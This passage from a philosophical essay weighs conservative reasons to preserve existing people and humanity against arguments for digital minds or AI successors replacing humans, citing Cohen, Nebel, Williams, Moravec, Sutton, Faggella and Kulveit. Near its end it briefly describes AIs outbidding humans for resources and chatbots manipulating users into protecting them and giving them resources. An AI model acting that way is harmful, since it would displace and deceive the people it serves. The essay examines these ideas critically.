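Bader also objects that if existing good things count for extra, perhaps existing bad things should count as extra bad. With the same multiplier, an existing misery of −10 would count as −15, so replacing it with a new misery of −12 would seem an improvement. Once the new misery exists, it would count as −18, and a society could go from bad to worse while approving of every step. Cohen's defenders can avoid this by limiting the bias to good things, but they need to explain why bad things should be treated differently.

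Bader suspects the mistake is to count the importance of existing things as extra units of value. He finds it more promising to say that existing things have a status people must respect. That would bring Cohen's position closer to a rule about conduct, and so to one form of the no-loss view.

However, Cohen's version of the bias belongs to the weighing view, because a large enough gain can always override it. If killing everyone were the only way to create the digital people, and their lives were about as good as human lives, then on the population estimates Torres reports, someone who simply added up the value would favor killing everyone even with a *k* of a billion. The bias makes much more difference when the new minds could exist without replacing anyone.

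### Scanning, gradual replacement and addition

Cohen imagined a man who surveys the parts of himself that are still flesh, including parts of his brain, and replaces the defective ones with perfect artificial substitutes. The man has been doing this for some time, and much of him is already artificial. Cohen called the scene "ghastly" and thought this reaction shows that everyone is conservative to some degree. He connected it with a third idea in conservatism, that people should accept some things as given instead of shaping everything to suit themselves.

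The reaction is weaker evidence than he suggests. A patient with an artificial hip has done the same thing on a small scale, and hardly anyone is horrified. If Chalmers is right that a person survives gradual replacement, the man still has his memories, still loves the people he loved before, and has lost only his flesh. A conservative can still regret that loss, though this is very different from regretting a death. Flesh might have particular value as a feature of the beings people happen to be, even if those beings are valuable in the first place because of their reason or self-awareness.

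The same question decides the case of destructive scanning. If a woman dies in the scanner and an em wakes up with her memories, someone has in effect destroyed *David* to make *Eve*. On the illustrative rule, the em's life would have to be worth more than 150 to justify this. If she survives as the em, nobody has replaced her, and the bias applies only to what she gave up, such as her body and the parts of her life that depended on it. Two people who fully share Cohen's conservatism could therefore disagree about uploading because one is an animalist and the other accepts the psychological approach.

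A conservative can take less comfort than other people in Parfit's claim that psychological continuity matters more than identity. Cohen's bias favours the particular thing, and even a perfect copy is a different thing. Someone who cherishes his wife in Cohen's sense can admit that her emulation has all her charm and memories and still think that he has lost her.

Cohen's bias doesn't count against adding digital minds without destroying anyone. He recognised that new valuable things can come into existence without destroying old ones. If engineers leave the woman alone and create the new mind worth 140 beside her, the total is 240 and nothing is lost. A nondestructive scan is also an addition, since the woman walks out of the clinic and an em begins its own life. By the same reasoning, a conservative could welcome artificial minds that live alongside humanity but oppose the same minds if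 they replaced it.

Yet adding new minds can lead to people being replaced. Kulveit and colleagues describe AIs outbidding people for land and energy, which could happen even if nobody intended to destroy anyone. A conservative who approves new minds one at a time would also have to consider their combined effect.

An addition can also spoil something without removing any part of it. Pugh and colleagues imagine a beautiful but incongruous glass tower built in the main quad of All Souls, Cohen's Oxford college. Even if the builders demolished nothing, the college would no longer be what it was. Similarly, humans might keep their towns, songs and languages in a world with a trillion minds faster than theirs, and still find that being human had become something else.

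### Limits on change instead of a ban

Cohen wanted All Souls to remain "what (but not therefore exactly as) it is". The college has installed plumbing and electricity without losing its identity, but it might lose it by turning the chapel into a gym. Pugh and colleagues call a change "organic" if it respects existing value in this way, roughly by continuing a thing's form and function without breaking people's sense of a shared history with it. Slow changes aren't always organic, since builders could put up a glass tower very slowly, and organic changes can be quick, since electricians might finish their work in a week. Pugh and colleagues admit they can't define the idea precisely.

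They conclude that Cohen's view limits how people should enhance themselves but doesn't support a general ban, and even counts in favour of some enhancements. A man who takes a drug to live thirty healthy years longer preserves something valuable, since ageing would otherwise destroy his memory and hearing and eventually kill him. As an example of a change the view counts against, they cite a proposal, discussed by the philosopher Robert Sparrow, to make all newborn children female. Even if the result were better by some measure, a conservative would have reason to reject it because it would break so radically with human life so far.

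Pugh and colleagues also answer the worry that wanting to improve humanity is disloyal to it. A wife who hopes her husband will overcome a fault still wants him and nobody else, unlike an adulterer who replaces his wife with someone he finds more charming. Her hope may be a sign of love. By this standard, a conservative need not oppose an em becoming wiser over the centuries while keeping her friends and her memories.

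They are less sure about the man with artificial parts. They suggest that anyone who accepts the conservative bias has some reason to prefer enhancements without synthetic substitutes, even if that means giving up a greater benefit. If so, that reason counts against gradually replacing the brain. But the suggestion depends on the idea of organic change, and they leave open whether anyone can develop that idea persuasively.

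Relationships are a harder case than bodies, because a person can damage one by changing only herself. In *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias*, Davies considers Agar's warning about radical cognitive enhancement. If only one partner in a couple enhances her mind, Agar expects her to lose interest in what they share, until they are like an adult and a child. If both enhance their minds, he expects their interests to diverge. Davies finds this too pessimistic, because a woman who outgrows Bach will probably still love music, and couples in which one partner has dementia often keep a relationship of great value. But he thinks the risk should make many people hesitate.

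An em who thinks a thousand times faster than her biological husband would live through nearly three years during each of his days. She could probably find a companion who thinks at her speed. Cohen's bias gives her a reason to slow down for her husband anyway, which she would not have if she cared only about the amount of companionship in her life.

In *An Evaluative Conservative Case for Biomedical Enhancement*, Danaher argues that conservatives should make enhancing human bodies and brains a priority. He starts from the conservative assumption that people should keep their current set of values even if another set might be better. He then argues that automation threatens those values and that enhancement could help protect them.

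Danaher gives the example of a surgeon who has spent her life mastering precise movements and learning how the body works. Her hospital buys robots that are more accurate and never tire. Patients may do better, but she loses work that was central to who she is. The hospital could instead have invested in drugs to steady her hands, reduce her fatigue and help her absorb new research. He makes similar arguments about governments that rely on algorithms few citizens can understand, and about private life, where machines may leave people with little to achieve for themselves.

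One objection is that conservatives should resist the robots as well as the drugs. Danaher agrees that this would be ideal but doubts it is feasible, because the incentives to automate are so strong. Another objection is that automation may advance much faster than human enhancement. He answers that this only makes enhancement more urgent.

That answer works only if enhanced humans have a reasonable chance of keeping up with advanced AI. If Carlsmith and Chalmers are right that biological humans won't, the surgeon could keep her work only by becoming something like Cohen's man with artificial parts. Danaher's argument might support even that, since Danaher wants to preserve a set of values that includes skilled work, but Cohen also wanted to preserve the particular beings who have the skills.

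### The charge of status quo bias

Status quo bias is an irrational preference for things to stay as they are. If it produces the reluctance to destroy *David*, that reluctance is poor evidence for Cohen's view. Bostrom and Ord (2006) devised two tests for the bias in *The Reversal Test*. They were writing about a hypothetical technology for increasing human intelligence, but the tests apply to anything that can vary by degrees.

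The reversal test has four steps:

1. Someone claims that increasing a quantity, such as human intelligence, would have bad consequences overall.
2. Ask her whether decreasing it would also be bad.
3. If she says yes, she implies that the current level is better than the levels on either side of it.
4. Very few of the possible levels can have this property, so she needs to explain why the current one should happen to be among them.

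LessWrong's entry on the *reversal test* applies it to lifespan. People who think longer lives would be bad should either welcome shorter ones or give strong reasons why the present length is best. Sometimes there are such reasons, such as when evolution has adapted a trait to its surroundings or when the change itself would be costly or dangerous. The test shifts the burden of proof to those who defend the current level, but it doesn't show that the level is wrong.

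Bostrom and Ord designed the double reversal test for people who give reasons of this kind. It can also use the example of lifespan:

1. Suppose a new disease is about to shorten people's lives.
2. Ask whether society should invest in better health care, so that people live as long as before. Most people would say yes.
3. Suppose the disease later disappears, so that with the better health care people would now live longer than they ever have.
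4. Ask whether society should dismantle the health care to bring lifespans back down. Anyone who says no seems to accept that longer lives are better, and so has reason to support the same investment even if the disease never comes.

In the last step, leaving things alone leads to longer lives, so status quo bias and the drawbacks of change now favour longer lives, where before they counted against them. Bostrom and Ord conclude that once people correct for the bias, the consequentialist case for cognitive enhancement is very strong. Clarke (2016) argues that the reversal test is useful in fewer situations than they recognised, and that they overlooked one way of meeting the burden of proof.

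Cohen answered in a footnote that the caveats in Bostrom and Ord's article mean it does not apply to his argument. Bostrom and Ord had asked only whether the long-term consequences of enhancement would be good on balance. Cohen could agree that they would be, since he never denied that *Eve* is the better statue. But a critic can respond that an intuition with a suspicious cause is unreliable whatever conclusion it supports. Pugh and colleagues do not find Cohen's discussion of the problem wholly persuasive, and think it is worse for particular value than for personal value. A bride can explain why her dress matters to her more easily than someone can explain wanting to keep a mediocre statue merely because it exists.

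The tests apply to some features of digital minds but not to others. Thinking speed varies by degrees, so anyone who says faster thinking would be bad should consider whether slower thinking would be good. The artificial share of a person's brain also varies by degrees, but for almost everyone it is already zero, so there is no reverse change to consider. Suppose instead that people discovered they had always been digital, and someone offered them bodies of flesh. If they would refuse, they are attached to the lives they have rather than to flesh itself.

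### Leaving the experience machine

The philosopher Felipe De Brigard ran a similar experiment with Nozick's experience machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* explains that Nozick asked in 1974 whether people would plug in for two years, and in 1989 whether they would do so for life. Once inside, they would not remember choosing it. Most people say they would refuse, and many philosophers infer that people value contact with reality as well as pleasant experience. But refusing also lets people keep the lives they already have, so they could be refusing for that reason instead.

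De Brigard separated the two motives by asking participants to imagine that their lives so far had taken place inside the machine, and that they could now leave. Different groups heard different things about their real lives. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported the results:

| What participants heard about their real life | Share who wanted to leave the machine |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% |
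| They are in a maximum security prison | 13% |
| They are multimillionaire artists in Monaco | 50% |

De Brigard asked participants to imagine that their lives were virtual and that they could leave for a real life of wealth in Monaco. Half chose to stay, though large majorities should have left if contact with reality mattered greatly to nearly everyone. In another version, participants found reality less appealing when told only that it was not at all like the life they knew. De Brigard concluded that people value the status quo, even when it is virtual. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) again points to status quo bias and adds risk aversion as another possible influence.

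The results don't show that familiarity is all that matters. Someone who cared only about familiarity would have stayed in every case, but at least half of the participants chose to leave in two of the three cases, and a few did so even when reality meant prison. The participants were also all students, who may have less to leave behind than older people.

Weijers, in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, argues that status quo bias best explains why people refuse to enter Nozick's experience machine. In his surveys, removing irrelevant distractions from Nozick's story changed the share of people choosing the machine by 16 percentage points. Asking them to choose for a stranger instead of themselves changed it by another 12, and arranging the story so that neither option was the stranger's status quo changed it by 12 more. Neutralising the status quo accounted for less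 than a third of the 40-point difference between Nozick's version and the final one.

Even that part may not be irrational. *Experience machine experiments* discusses Basil Smith's suggestion that De Brigard's participants may have wanted to keep their relationships. Leaving the machine would mean losing everyone they had ever known. A woman who won't abandon her husband and children for a fortune in Monaco isn't obviously making a mistake, even if she has just learned that she met them in a simulation. Weijers has replied that status quo bias would still have some influence after allowing for this.

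If these findings carry over to uploading, ems would be as reluctant to move into bodies of flesh as humans are to become ems. That would weaken the claim that flesh is better, but not Cohen's view, since he would expect both groups to have reason to keep what they have.

### Whether favouring what exists can be rational

Cohen's view still needs an explanation of why existence should matter. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, offers one but first rejects Cohen's version as too broad. A chalk drawing on a footpath can be valuable, but nobody has reason to make it last forever. There is also no reason to hold on to a pleasant sensation, though it is valuable, when a more pleasant one could follow. And if All Souls had just turned itself into a Christian rock record label, Cohen's principle would give some support to keeping the record label and none to changing back.

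Nebel also considers the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's alternative, that people have reason to preserve the valuable things they themselves value. This explains why nobody tries to preserve a passing sensation. But it gives people no reason to protect a beautiful wilderness that no one has ever seen, and Nebel thinks they do have a reason to protect it.

He bases his own version on what is good or bad for the thing in question. Applied to people, the argument has three steps:

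1. If someone is worth caring about for her own sake, others have reason to want her life to go well.
2. It is usually better for a person who exists to go on living, because her life as a whole will then be better.
3. It can't be better for someone to come into existence than never to exist, because if she never existed, there would be nobody for whom that was worse.

Killing a woman to create a happier em therefore takes something from her without saving anyone else from a loss. Nebel contrasts this with money. A man who loses one $10 bill and gains another has nothing to regret, because the bills matter only for what they can buy. Nebel thinks a happier replacement can't make up for a death in the same way, because each person's good is separate from everyone else's.

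For individuals, this is a good answer to the charge of status quo bias. Under Bostrom and Ord's tests, a preference is suspect if it depends on the starting point. On Nebel's account, some preferences should depend on it. If only one of the woman and the em exists, there is reason to keep that one. Parents who wouldn't exchange their daughter for a cleverer child would have been just as unwilling to exchange the cleverer child if she had been born instead, and they would have been right in either case.

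The answer is much less help to someone who wants to preserve the current average lifespan or level of intelligence, because an average has no wellbeing and is not worth caring about for its own sake. So even if the reversal tests don't challenge people's wish to keep one another, they remain a serious challenge to anyone who wants to keep human traits exactly as they are.

Nebel's third step is the easiest to dispute. Someone who holds the total view can agree that the em would have missed nothing and still count the em's happiness as a reason to create her. Nebel has shown how it can be rational to favour an existing person, but other reasons can outweigh the reason his principle gives to preserve that person. Like Cohen's bias, the principle therefore allows replacement when the gain is large enough.

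Nebel's principle also protects ems, once they exist and their lives are worth caring about, because it doesn't favour humans as such. A society that had replaced its biological humans with ems and later regretted it couldn't simply delete the ems to bring the humans back. Nebel thinks people may have reason to restore something they have lost and also reason not to destroy what replaced it, and that the stronger reason will vary from case to case.

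The principle may not protect the species. Suppose every living human has a long and happy life, and all of them freely choose to have digital children instead of biological ones. No person loses anything. The principle would count against this only if humanity itself were worth caring about for its own sake, and if ending could be bad for humanity. Nebel is inclined to include works of art and relationships among the things that matter in this way, and he thinks that natural kinds can fare well or badly, but he doesn't insist on either view. Someone who thinks that only beings with feelings matter for their own sake could use his argument to protect every human now alive, but not to object to there being no humans after them.

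## Loyalty to humanity and the case for successors

In a hypothetical peaceful succession, the last human beings die of old age, having all freely chosen not to have children, and leave behind a civilisation of AI successors who feel as much as people do. The successors write music in human traditions, carry on human science and treat one another kindly. Nobody has killed anyone and hardly any human value is missing, so the succession is not clearly a loss under either Nebel's principle or the fragility of value. People who still think it is a loss need a reason to care about human beings as such, while those who welcome it need a reason to think that such successors can take humanity's place.

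### Important to us

In *The Human Prejudice*, the philosopher Bernard Williams defends loyalty to human beings without claiming that they are the best creatures in the universe. His argument has four steps:

1. Things are important only from some point of view, and there is no cosmic point of view.
2. From the human point of view, the fact that a creature is human often matters in itself.
3. Someone who looks for a deeper justification, such as human intelligence or culture, either appeals to cosmic importance again or names more things that matter to humans.
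4. People may therefore favour human beings because they are human.

The first step also rules out the idea that the size of the universe makes human life absurd, since there is no cosmic standard that human life could fail to meet. Williams illustrates the second step by noting that people who hear there are human beings in a burning building send all the help they can, without asking anything more about them.

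The third step is the most doubtful. The philosopher Julian Savulescu replied that a person can think suffering is bad without believing in any cosmic order. Grau (2016) defends Williams in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, writing that Williams doesn't object to someone who values reason and feeling but not humanity, and would only deny that this person's values have a firmer foundation than his own. That defence is fair, but it makes the conclusion modest, because Williams can't show that someone who sincerely cares about consciousness, and not about whether humans have it, has made a mistake.

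He does try to show that she can't live by a wholly impartial view. Some philosophers judge actions by asking what an ideal observer who feels everyone's suffering equally would want. Williams thought that anyone who felt all the suffering in the world, even for a few seconds, would want to annihilate the planet. Peter Singer, a utilitarian critic of favouring one's own species, answered that an observer who also felt everyone's happiness would not want this. Grau doubts that the happiness would be much consolation. Even if Grau is right, a judge can weigh two people's claims fairly without feeling what either of them feels, so Williams's scenario is a weak objection to impartial judgement.

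In Williams's best-known case, benevolent and reasonable aliens are far better than humans at running peaceful societies. They have learned that too much cultural independence causes trouble, so they plan to painlessly rid people of their prejudices and some of their cultural peculiarities. Some humans would collaborate on principle, while others would resist under a banner such as "Defend humanity". Williams thought the resisters would be appealing to a loyalty that people already have but have never had to spell out.

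He then supposed that the aliens, who know human history well, conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until humans are gone. Someone who had given up every merely human attachment might have to agree. If she hesitated, her reluctance might be one more prejudice. Williams thought the only question left would be, "Which side are you on?"

Singer answered that he would side with whoever does what is right, though he found it far-fetched that a fair judge could reach such a verdict. Savulescu suggested that people might resist out of self-interest. Grau objects that this changes the subject, because Williams had asked whether resistance could be morally justified without appealing to loyalty. The story therefore persuades people who already feel that loyalty, but Singer can accept the conclusion that was meant to embarrass him.

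The peaceful succession also differs from the alien story in that the aliens do something to people who object, while the last generation of humans has no enemy and doesn't want to be rescued. Loyalty gives people an obvious reason to stand by humans under threat, but it is less obvious that it gives them a reason to make sure there are always more humans.

### What the living need from the future

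Samuel Scheffler's work supplies a reason of that second kind. In Minds Almost Meeting's *Future Generations*, the philosopher Agnes Callard describes to Hanson a case from Scheffler's book *Death and the Afterlife*, in which people learn that no more babies will ever be born. Nobody dies early. Scheffler nevertheless expects most of what people do to stop seeming worthwhile. His argument runs roughly as follows:

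1. Much of what people do has a point partly because others will live after them.
2. If people learned that nobody would, they would lose their sense that most of it was meaningful.
3. The existence of future generations therefore matters greatly to people alive now.

A scientist whose cure will take sixty years to develop, for example, would have nobody to cure. Callard says the prospect fills her with panic and seems more horrifying than her own death, or even the death of everyone she knows. But she is also troubled by how much Scheffler's view rests on the next generation. Some generation has to be the last. If its members' lives have no meaning, the generation before them was working for people whose lives have no meaning, and so on back to the present, which would make humanity a pyramid scheme.

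Hanson thinks she exaggerates. He compares the last generation to colonists on Mars who see an asteroid destroy the Earth. They would grieve for the 99% of humanity that was gone, but he expects they would be more committed to the 1% that remained. He thinks people can take pride in belonging to humanity, as they do in belonging to a family, and want it to continue without thinking their own lives would be worthless if it didn't. This answers the pyramid problem but also weakens Scheffler's second step, since people who react as Hanson expects would still find a good deal worth doing.

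Neither Hanson nor Callard has evidence about how people would really react. Hanson once asked people to compare two civilisations of ten billion people in total, one with a billion in each of ten generations and the other with a million in each of 10,000 generations. He recalls that people clearly preferred the longer one, though he wasn't sure whether he had ever run the question as a survey. If his impression is right, people care about continuity through time as well as the number of lives. Callard offers a less flattering explanation, that people imagine themselves in each civilisation and want to be far from the end.

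Scheffler's argument, as Callard tells it, leaves open how human our successors must be. In the peaceful succession, a cure for a human disease would lose its point, but a mathematician could expect the successors to use her theorem, and a composer could hope they would love his quartet. A couple who wanted grandchildren would get nothing from the succession. So how strongly the argument counts against the peaceful succession depends on what each person had hoped the future would contain.

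Johann Frick holds that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake, and that the fitting response is to sustain it into the future. This reason for keeping humanity going doesn't depend on anyone's hopes, and it differs from wanting as many happy lives as possible. Similarly, someone who thinks the Welsh language is valuable has a reason to keep it alive but no reason to maximise its number of speakers.

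If final value lies in human beings, the peaceful succession is a loss even though it is bad for nobody. But Frick's example of generations that live and die in ignorance of one another suggests that more matters than the survival of human bodies. If what matters is a long shared effort of thinking, making and remembering, the AI successors would sustain it better than those generations do.

### The comparison with racism

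All these views favour human beings in some way. Critics say that favouring someone for being human is no better than favouring someone for being white, because in both cases the reason given is that the person belongs to one's own group.

Williams replied that racism and favouring human beings have worked differently. Racists rarely treated race as a sufficient reason once they had to justify themselves. They claimed that black people were less intelligent or less moral, which was false and served to keep the system in place. People who favour human beings openly give the fact that someone is human as their reason, and don't rely on a further story. Williams admitted that this doesn't prove the attitude is innocent, since it could be a very deep prejudice.

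Kahane, Pugh and Savulescu (2016), in *Bio-Conservatism, Partiality, and The Human Nature Objection to Enhancement*, find the reply unconvincing because a racist could also treat race as a basic reason, and it is an accident of history that most have not. They argue that the difference arose because, as far as anyone knows, only humans can understand the claim that being human matters. Nobody outside the favoured group has therefore ever demanded a justification, as the victims of racism could. Grau answers that an accidental fact about people can still be a deep fact about them. That is true, but racists could have said the same about their own attitudes.

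Conscious digital minds would make this problem much worse for Williams, because they could demand a justification too. He relied on the fact that other animals can't argue back, so the only question about them is how humans should treat them. He thought a white man who saw women or people of colour that way would already be prejudiced. A human who saw an articulate em that way would be making a similar mistake. Williams came close to saying this when he wrote that anyone who took this attitude to intelligent aliens would have seriously underestimated the problem. His reply to the charge of racism may therefore justify putting humans before cattle but not putting them before ems.

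*Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, a set of teaching notes on the essay, also points out that some group loyalties are admirable and others are shameful, so calling partiality to humanity a loyalty doesn't settle which it is. Departures from equal treatment normally need justification, and the notes raise the question of why this partiality should be exempt.

Savulescu has argued that species membership is too arbitrary to matter. He imagines people discovering that half the human population is made of silicon instead of carbon. They probably wouldn't mind much, so he infers that species was never what they cared about. Grau replies that people use "human" for a kind of creature they live among and belong with, not for a genetic code, and that they would go on calling their silicon neighbours human. This reply preserves the idea of loyalty to humanity but makes it harder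 to use against digital minds. If neighbours made of silicon can be human, it is hard to see why an em who remembers growing up on the same street can't be.

### Partiality with a reason behind it

Kahane and colleagues think that partiality to humanity can be reasonable, but only if it is grounded in a valuable relationship. They change Williams's example so that the human beings in the burning building are permanently unconscious, and suggest that people then feel much less need to mobilise every resource to save them. They infer that the usual reason to rescue humans is mainly that they are persons, meaning beings, potentially including aliens, with capacities such as autonomy and awareness of themselves over time.

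They borrow two conditions from the philosopher Thomas Hurka to explain the part of the reason that is special to humanity. People can justifiably be partial to those with whom they share a history, if that history has produced good things. A former SS soldier has a long history with his comrades, but an evil one, so it justifies no loyalty. A perfect replica of a man's wife has all her good qualities but no history with him, so he has no reason to favour the replica. On this account, sharing a race or sex is not a valuable relationship.

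Humanity seems to meet both conditions. Humans alone have shared the history in which they developed the capacities that make them persons, and that history has produced science, art and a great deal of happiness. Since most people never meet, their reasons to favour one another are weaker than those between friends, but they can break a tie when a rescuer must choose between saving a human and a friendly alien. Kahane and colleagues also think that people would be permitted to save humanity instead of a more valuable alien civilisation, at least up to a point, as a mother may put her family before the greater good. Because this permission has a limit, theirs is a weighing view. And since they call the choice permissible, someone who saved the aliens instead wouldn't necessarily be acting wrongly.

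They argue that partiality of this kind can't support a blanket objection to human enhancement, for three reasons:

1. Reasons to protect persons are stronger. If making people morally better were the way to prevent global destruction by bioterrorists, that would outweigh the wish to keep human nature as it is.
2. Some enhancements serve the shared human project. People who cooperate better could pursue their traditions more successfully.
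3. A change counts against partiality only if it breaks the continuity of human history or people's connections with one another. Human lifespans have risen dramatically in the past century without doing either.

Kahane and colleagues add that even a complete change in human nature could preserve this continuity if it came gradually. The stages in between could link a species to its distant past, much as Parfit's overlapping chains of memory link an old man to a childhood he has forgotten. Partiality therefore supports resisting sudden and radical transformations, and they accept that it can justify refusing to replace humans with superior "posthumans".

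Loyalty to humanity is a weak consideration, but before any AI successors exist, it gives people some reason to have human children instead of building replacements, because a being that nobody creates suffers no harm. Once the successors are conscious persons, they have the same claim to protection as other persons, and partiality toward humans can do little more than break ties. Someone who wants to act on loyalty to humanity would have to do so before then.

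### Three cases for successors

The roboticist Hans Moravec was not alarmed by machines that might surpass people. Jan Kulveit (2025), in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, quotes him describing future machines as humanity's progeny, or "mind children", built in its likeness and more powerful. The thought can be set out in three steps:

1. Parents are not alarmed when their children take over from them, and may be proud if the children surpass them.
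2. Future machines will be humanity's children, because humans will have made them in their own image.
3. Humanity should therefore be no more alarmed by its machines than parents are by their children.

Moravec argues that succession would be good, or at least nothing to fear, and his argument would apply even if people could easily prevent succession. But parents who are happy to be succeeded by their children usually have particular children in mind. A mother who learned that her daughter would have no future, and that a machine designed by strangers would inherit the world, wouldn't be comforted to hear that the machine was a child of humanity. The comparison to children fits ems more closely, since an em could be her daughter if the psychological approach to identity is right.

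The computer scientist Richard Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, in which machines learn from experience by trial and reward. Sutton (2026), in *The future of AI*, a talk given that February, presents AI as part of the history of the universe:

1. The arrival of AI can be seen as a major stage that the universe was bound to reach next.
2. If it is, people should embrace it with courage, pride and a sense of adventure.

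Sutton had described this step in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. *Richard Sutton father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*, a summary of the interview, quotes him on a transition from replicators to designed minds. Living things copy themselves, but in his view people would understand how designed minds work and could therefore change them in new ways and at different speeds.

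Sutton's conclusion assumes that succession is good, which its inevitability wouldn't show. A patient who learns that his death is inevitable may face it with courage, but he has no reason to be proud of it. The transition to design might be as important as Sutton thinks and still be terrible, because people can change a mind they understand for the worse as well as for the better. Sutton does believe that the result will be good. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* reports that he called the development of AI an "unalloyed good", though he expected superintelligent agents to take several decades. His argument depends on that belief whether or not succession is inevitable.

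People can also embrace AI as the next step without accepting that humans will disappear. In the same talk, Sutton recommends decentralised cooperation over centralised control driven by fear, for AI as well as for people. A world that followed this principle would presumably give humans some say in whether they were replaced.

Daniel Faggella, the AI market researcher who organised the New York symposium, makes no appeal to inevitability. Faggella, in *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*, an interview with Sutton, presents his series as an inquiry into how to define and create a worthy successor. Vox reports the argument he gave the symposium, in which consciousness is a flame and humanity is a torch that carries it:

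1. It may be that nothing in the universe is rarer or more precious than consciousness, which makes experience and moral value possible.
2. Humanity matters as a carrier of consciousness, and may not be the best one.
3. AI might spread consciousness much further, and create kinds of bliss and moral value that people can't imagine.
4. If so, people should let it.

The argument implies that a worthy successor would have to be conscious, able to spread consciousness further than humans could, and capable of valuable experiences beyond theirs. Bostrom's economy of unconscious modules would not qualify, however productive it was. One AI company researcher at the symposium told Vox that it would be fine if no humans survived, because AIs had learned from human text and the human spirit would in some sense live on. That would not be enough by Faggella's standard, because a machine could learn from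 every book ever written and still feel nothing.

The second step treats people as mere containers for something valuable, which is what Cohen complained that utilitarians do. But even someone who accepts this step can reject the conclusion. If AIs can carry consciousness to other galaxies while humans keep their own, Faggella's reasons favour creating the AIs but don't support ending humanity. They would support replacement only if humans and successors competed for something that both needed, which raises the problem of how the two should share resources. A commenter in *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism* takes a similar view of an imagined, improved forest. The commenter would be elated if it existed somewhere and would let it replace many poorer forests, but not every forest on Earth, because variety has value.

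The peaceful succession would not clearly be an improvement by Faggella's criteria. Its AI civilisation keeps human art, knowledge and kindness, but a successor that only matched humanity would give people no reason to step aside. Moravec's argument requires less of a successor, since parents can be content with children who do no better than they did.

### Why such views might spread

Kulveit explains why people hold these views in a way that doesn't depend on whether the views are true. Many people who build AI know the arguments that it could be disastrous, yet want to think of themselves as good. Others grieve at the thought that machines will make human achievements obsolete. The belief that replacing humanity would be heroic or inevitable relieves both discomforts, so Kulveit expects it to catch on. He thinks it will borrow from already popular ideas, such as guilt about what humans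 have done to nature, or the campaign against speciesism, which can make defending humanity look like bigotry. Chatbots may also help it spread, since those that claim to be conscious or form emotional bonds with users can get people to protect them and give them resources.

As Kulveit recognises, this kind of explanation doesn't refute a belief. The opposite view can be explained in a similar way. Evolution would have led people to feel that their own kind matters whether or not it does, and it is comforting to belong to the kind that matters most. Kulveit supports his explanation with quotations, and doesn't measure whether the people who feel the most tension are the most likely to change their minds. His account gives people drawn to successionism a reason to check their motives, but it doesn't establish what any one person's motives are.

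His direct objections are more damaging. He says that most humans want their children to inherit the future, so those who want AI to replace humanity would mostly have to rely on force or trickery. Vox's reporter also says that most people are not okay with being replaced. Faggella told a speaker who wanted AI to remain a tool that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him. These are impressions, not survey results, but it is significant that Faggella shares them.

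The objection doesn't apply to the peaceful succession if the last humans chose freely. It would apply if persuasive machines had talked them out of having children, and outsiders might find it hard to tell which had happened.

Kulveit also says that humans could become much wiser, individually and collectively, and that the decision should wait until they are. This should appeal even to someone who favours succession, provided that waiting doesn't make a good succession much less likely. He also accuses successionists of defending the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable, then acting as if they had shown that the form now likely would be good. Moravec's and Faggella's arguments support at most the modest claim. They give no reason to think that the AIs companies are building will resemble children or carry a flame.

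### Who counts as one of us

Whether the peaceful succession is a loss depends on what makes someone a proper object of loyalty. The four likeliest answers have different implications for ems and for the AI successors in this case:

| Basis of loyalty | Em | AI successor |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | No | No |
| Descent | Yes, if a copy of a human brain counts as a descendant | Only in the sense that humans designed it |
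| Shared history | Yes, if the em continues the life of the person scanned | Partly, since it inherits the results |
| Shared values | Yes, unless someone edits them out | Yes, by assumption |

A biological basis for loyalty counts most clearly against both, but it has the least support. Kahane and colleagues deny that biological similarity is enough for a valuable relationship, and Grau's defence of Williams would let silicon neighbours count as human.

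Descent has more appeal, but people don't embrace their descendants unconditionally. Hanson describes a grocer whose family has kept the same shop for ten generations and whose children would rather work in software. It would be absurd for the grocer to disown them for that. But if the children became committed Nazis, many parents would reject them. Hanson reports that some readers feel the same way about his ems and would rather everything ended than have such descendants.

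Shared values don't seem to be enough for loyalty. If they were, people should feel the same loyalty to kind, musical aliens from another galaxy who had never heard of humans, and hardly anyone would. People might admire those aliens and wish them well, but they wouldn't think of them as family. The peaceful succession could therefore involve a loss of the kind that loyalty is about, even if the successors shared human values.

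Shared history explains both reactions best, and it gives ems a strong claim to loyalty. In Hurka's example, a replica of a man's wife has no claim on him because she was never part of his life. But a wife's em remembers the marriage and may be the same person who lived it. An animalist would deny that she is the same person, but even the animalist's neighbours might come to treat her as one of them after living beside her for forty years.

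The AI successors' claim depends on how they came to inherit the world. Machines that had only read about humanity would know its history without having been part of it, like a biographer of someone else's family. But if humans and AIs had worked, argued and mourned together for centuries, the AIs would share a history with humanity, and the last generation of people could reasonably regard them as their own.

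Such survivors might also feel the loss most. If they had really inherited human kindness and attachment, they would miss the people they had known and might wish some humans were still alive. Successors who noticed no difference once the humans were gone would, even if they played music, lack something people have always had.

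## How losses and gains could be compared

Someone can feel loyal to humanity and still think that a large enough gain would justify replacing it. To apply the weighing view to a particular future, she has to settle four things:

1. What counts as a loss or a gain.
2. Whose losses and gains count, and whether that includes minds that don't exist yet.
3. What scale allows her to compare them.
4. How likely each loss and gain is.

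A different answer to any one of these four questions can reverse the verdict. Hanson's ratings of 5 and 4.9 depend on answers to all four, so readers can't tell from the ratings alone exactly where he and Caplan disagree.

### Judging a society by its kindness

People who imagine a distant society seem to care mostly about what its members are like. *Collective futures* (Bain, Hornsey and colleagues, 2013) reports eight studies in which 595 participants pictured the year 2050 after some change. In one study the world had brought climate change under control, and in others abortion laws were looser, marijuana was legal or a religious group had gained power. Participants rated how this society would differ from today's in its problems and progress and in people's character and values. The researchers then compared these ratings with participants' current attitudes and intentions, such as whether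 they would vote for a Muslim politician. Only expected benevolence, meaning how warm and moral people would be, was consistently linked to those attitudes and intentions independently of the other ratings.

Hanson cites the study in *Choices*, a chapter of *The Age of Em*, as one simple way to evaluate the em era. By this standard, it matters a lot whether ems are honest and caring, and very little whether they are poor or free. He suspects that people think about the far future abstractly, and that praising kindness is a way of showing respect for social norms. In a blog post, *What About The Future Matters?*, he calls the result sad because future people will care about many things besides their own benevolence. He also says he isn't happy with the study's statistics.

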